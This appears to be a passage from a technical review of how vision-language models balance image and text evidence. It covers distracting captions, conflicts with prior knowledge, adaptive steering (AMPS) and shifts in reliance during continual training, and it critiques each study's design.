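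Images can also influence a model more than text does. Zhou and colleagues built a third set from existing benchmarks, with hard reading questions on the text side. Irrelevant captions distracted the two Qwen2.5-VL models more than irrelevant images did, but images were more distracting for four of the other five models. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, lost 8.8% of its right answers about the text when an image was added and 5.3% of its right answers about the image when a caption was added. It was also weaker at reading, with 66% right from the text alone and 85% from the image alone. The seven models tended to be more easily distracted when answering from the modality on which they were less accurate.

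Which modality a model follows can depend on how hard the individual picture is to read. Zhou and colleagues measured the margin between the right option and the best wrong one when the model had only the image. A small margin predicted that the caption would later change the answer, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the basic set and 0.92 on the set from existing benchmarks. An additive model would behave the same way. If a misleading caption contributes −1, it changes an answer with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 3.

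### False statements and prior knowledge

A caption can also state something false. In the swaps between patients described earlier (Selective Modality Shifting), most VLMs followed the wrong report. A VLM's prior knowledge can also lead it to contradict the picture.

Lu and colleagues built VTK-Bench to separate the two. Each of its 300 samples has three possible answers, one from the image, one from a statement in the question and one from common knowledge. For the drone with eight propellers, the statement mentions six. They kept a sample for a model only if it chose the common answer both when image, text and common knowledge all agreed and when it received a general question without an image. They then recorded which answer the model chose in two versions of the conflict. These are the results for 6 of the 11 open models:

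| Model | Follows the image (%) | Follows the text (%) | Follows prior knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 69.9 | 1.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.9 | 6.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 55.7 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 37.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 17.9 | 39.6 | 42.5 |

All 11 models followed prior knowledge more often than the false statement. As Qwen3-VL models increased in size, they followed the statement much less often, while their use of prior knowledge fell more slowly.

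The design probably overstates the role of prior knowledge. The common-knowledge answer is always option A, even in the two preliminary checks, while the image and text answers switch between B and C. A model that always chose A would pass both checks and score 100% for prior knowledge. The checks also don't establish that a model can read the unusual picture. When image, text and common knowledge all agree, a model can pass without using the image. A model that can't count eight propellers may choose the usual four because it has no better evidence.

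Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, check what a model can see before blaming the prior. They give VLMs a picture and a caption with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. Without the picture, a model may fill in "volleyball". Three kinds of question then test what it perceives:

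1. Is soccer being played in the image?
2. Are the women playing soccer?
3. Are the women playing volleyball?

They compared cases where the model kept its wrong word after seeing the picture with cases where it corrected the word. When the model kept the wrong word, accuracy was only about 10 points lower on the first two kinds of question but 34 points lower on the third. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, answered 16% of the third kind correctly when it kept the wrong word and 60% when it corrected it. The models could usually find the soccer but also accepted the volleyball. Some of this may come from a habit of answering "yes", which is right for the first two kinds of question and wrong for the third.

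Fang and colleagues then looked only at cases where a model had answered all of these questions correctly. They measured the strength of the prior by comparing the model's probability for its own guess with its probability for the correct word, both without the image. A score of 0.99 means that the guess is 99 times as likely. In an additive model, the image could overcome this prior only with a margin above ln(99) = 4.6.

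When the prior was below 0.99, the five models completed between 92.6% and 98.3% of the captions correctly. When it was 0.99 or above, they completed between 89.9% and 95.6% correctly. Accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower with the stronger prior for all five models, but some groups had only about 50 cases, so no single model's result is convincing. Even a very strong prior rarely overrode a picture that the model had read correctly.

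To test whether the prior causes these errors, Fang and colleagues reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing the meaning. In one, "holding up to her" became "holding in front of her". They collected 500 such pairs, in which the new wording could change the final word even though the model's answers about the picture stayed correct. The pairs show that such errors happen but not how often, because Fang and colleagues selected them for the effect. New wording may also change the output for reasons other than the prior.

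### Adjusting reliance for each sample

If the balance between text and image differs from sample to sample, a single correction will be too strong for some samples and too weak for others. *AMPS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and uses steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. In the model tested, moderate steering moved answers towards the chosen modality, but strong steering produced repetitive, nonsensical or empty outputs, and this happened at lower strengths for some inputs than for others.

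AMPS measures how much each modality contributes to a sample and sets the strength accordingly:

1. Add random noise to the model's stored representation of the image tokens, and separately to that of the text tokens.
2. Measure how sensitive the output is to each disturbance, using gradients, and convert the two results into shares.
3. Compare the image's share with the average for the same task, and scale the steering vector up or down by the relative difference.
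4. Train a small network to predict the scaled vector from the model's activations, so that new inputs don't need the first three steps.

By the published formula, an input on which the image contributes more than usual gets a stronger push.

The tests used MC², a benchmark in which the image and text support different answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models followed the requested modality. The middle column gives results for an earlier method that also predicts a vector for each input, but without the scaling.

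| Model | Requested modality | No steering | Without scaling | AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image | 42.0 | 54.0 | 73.0 |
| | Text | 57.6 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Image | 12.7 | 19.5 | 49.7 |
| | Text | 85.2 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

Scaling helped a lot when steering the models towards the image but very little when steering them towards the text, which they already tended to follow. A model can still be wrong when it follows the requested modality. To use AMPS on real posts, a system would have to know which modality to request, and AMPS doesn't determine that. The image's share also doesn't measure difficulty directly, so the answer margin from *Moground* might be a better signal of which samples need help.

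Zhou and colleagues had less success with steering, finding no single direction in the activations that repaired distracted answers. The only edit that worked used the model's activations from the run without the caption, and that run already gives the right answer. Instructions didn't help either. On the basic questions, telling models that the caption might be irrelevant raised the average distraction rate from 7.6% to 8.3%, and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 12.0%. Fine-tuning on examples with missing or misleading captions lowered the rate to 3.7%, and accuracy on four general benchmarks changed by an average of 0.1 points.

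### When accuracy stays and reliance moves

Reliance can also change if developers keep training a model after it has passed its tests. In *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on one task after another and tested it on the earlier ones. They treated the image, the words of the question, text recognised in the image, and the elements of charts as separate inputs. To measure reliance on each, they suppressed it and recorded how much the output changed and how much the loss rose.

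A common way to preserve a model's old abilities is to train the new version to reproduce the old version's outputs. This reduced the average accuracy loss on earlier tasks from 3.41% to 1.82%. But among the comparisons where accuracy had barely dropped, 64.7% showed a large change in reliance. On samples that both versions got right, the most important input differed 35.9% of the time. The changes were largest on questions about charts, documents and text in images.

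Adding a loss term that penalises changes in reliance lowered the two figures to 10.8% and 14.6%. The full method averaged 64.1% accuracy on this sequence of tasks, compared with 61.7% without the new term, and used 1.56 times the computing resources of ordinary training.

The percentage of samples whose most important input changes may exaggerate the change, because two inputs of nearly equal importance can switch ranks after a tiny shift. The method also uses the previous version as its reference, so if that version relied on a shortcut, the new term preserves it.

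The opening example shows that accuracy can stay the same while a model changes which modality it relies on. Suppose the text and image cues each agree with the label 80% of the time. A model that switches from the image cue to the text cue during further training still scores 80% on the ordinary test. If the text cue later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy also falls to 10%.

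### Does the bias cause the failures?

The coloured-digit experiments give the strongest evidence that relying on one modality causes errors when data shift. The same kinds of network reached 99% accuracy when the colours kept their meaning and 40–57% when the colours changed, and the errors followed the old colours. In the coloured-digit experiment by Wu and colleagues described earlier, giving the slower modality extra training steps doubled accuracy under the shift. Both results are what one would expect if reliance on colour caused the errors.

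VQA-CP is weaker evidence because its test also includes new combinations of question and answer, and because a high score may come from a second bias that happens to fit the test.

Current VLMs may rely on text partly because they read images poorly, which leaves them little evidence to weigh against a caption. Zhou and colleagues made images harder to read by shrinking them for each of their seven models. As accuracy from the image fell, distraction rose along almost the same line that linked the different models. Larger Qwen3-VL models followed the image more often in VTK-Bench, but they probably read images better too, so the comparison can't separate a weaker preference for text from better vision.

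Poor vision doesn't explain the whole problem, however. Fine-tuning by Zhou and colleagues halved distraction on the basic questions but barely changed the models' general ability, so at least part of the problem lies in how a model weighs its inputs. That experiment measured distraction, not accuracy on data from a new source.

How much accuracy a model loses in practice depends on how often the new data contain misleading input. The open models lost 27.4% of their correct answers when every caption was written to mislead them. If only one post in twenty had such a caption, they would lose about 1.4%.
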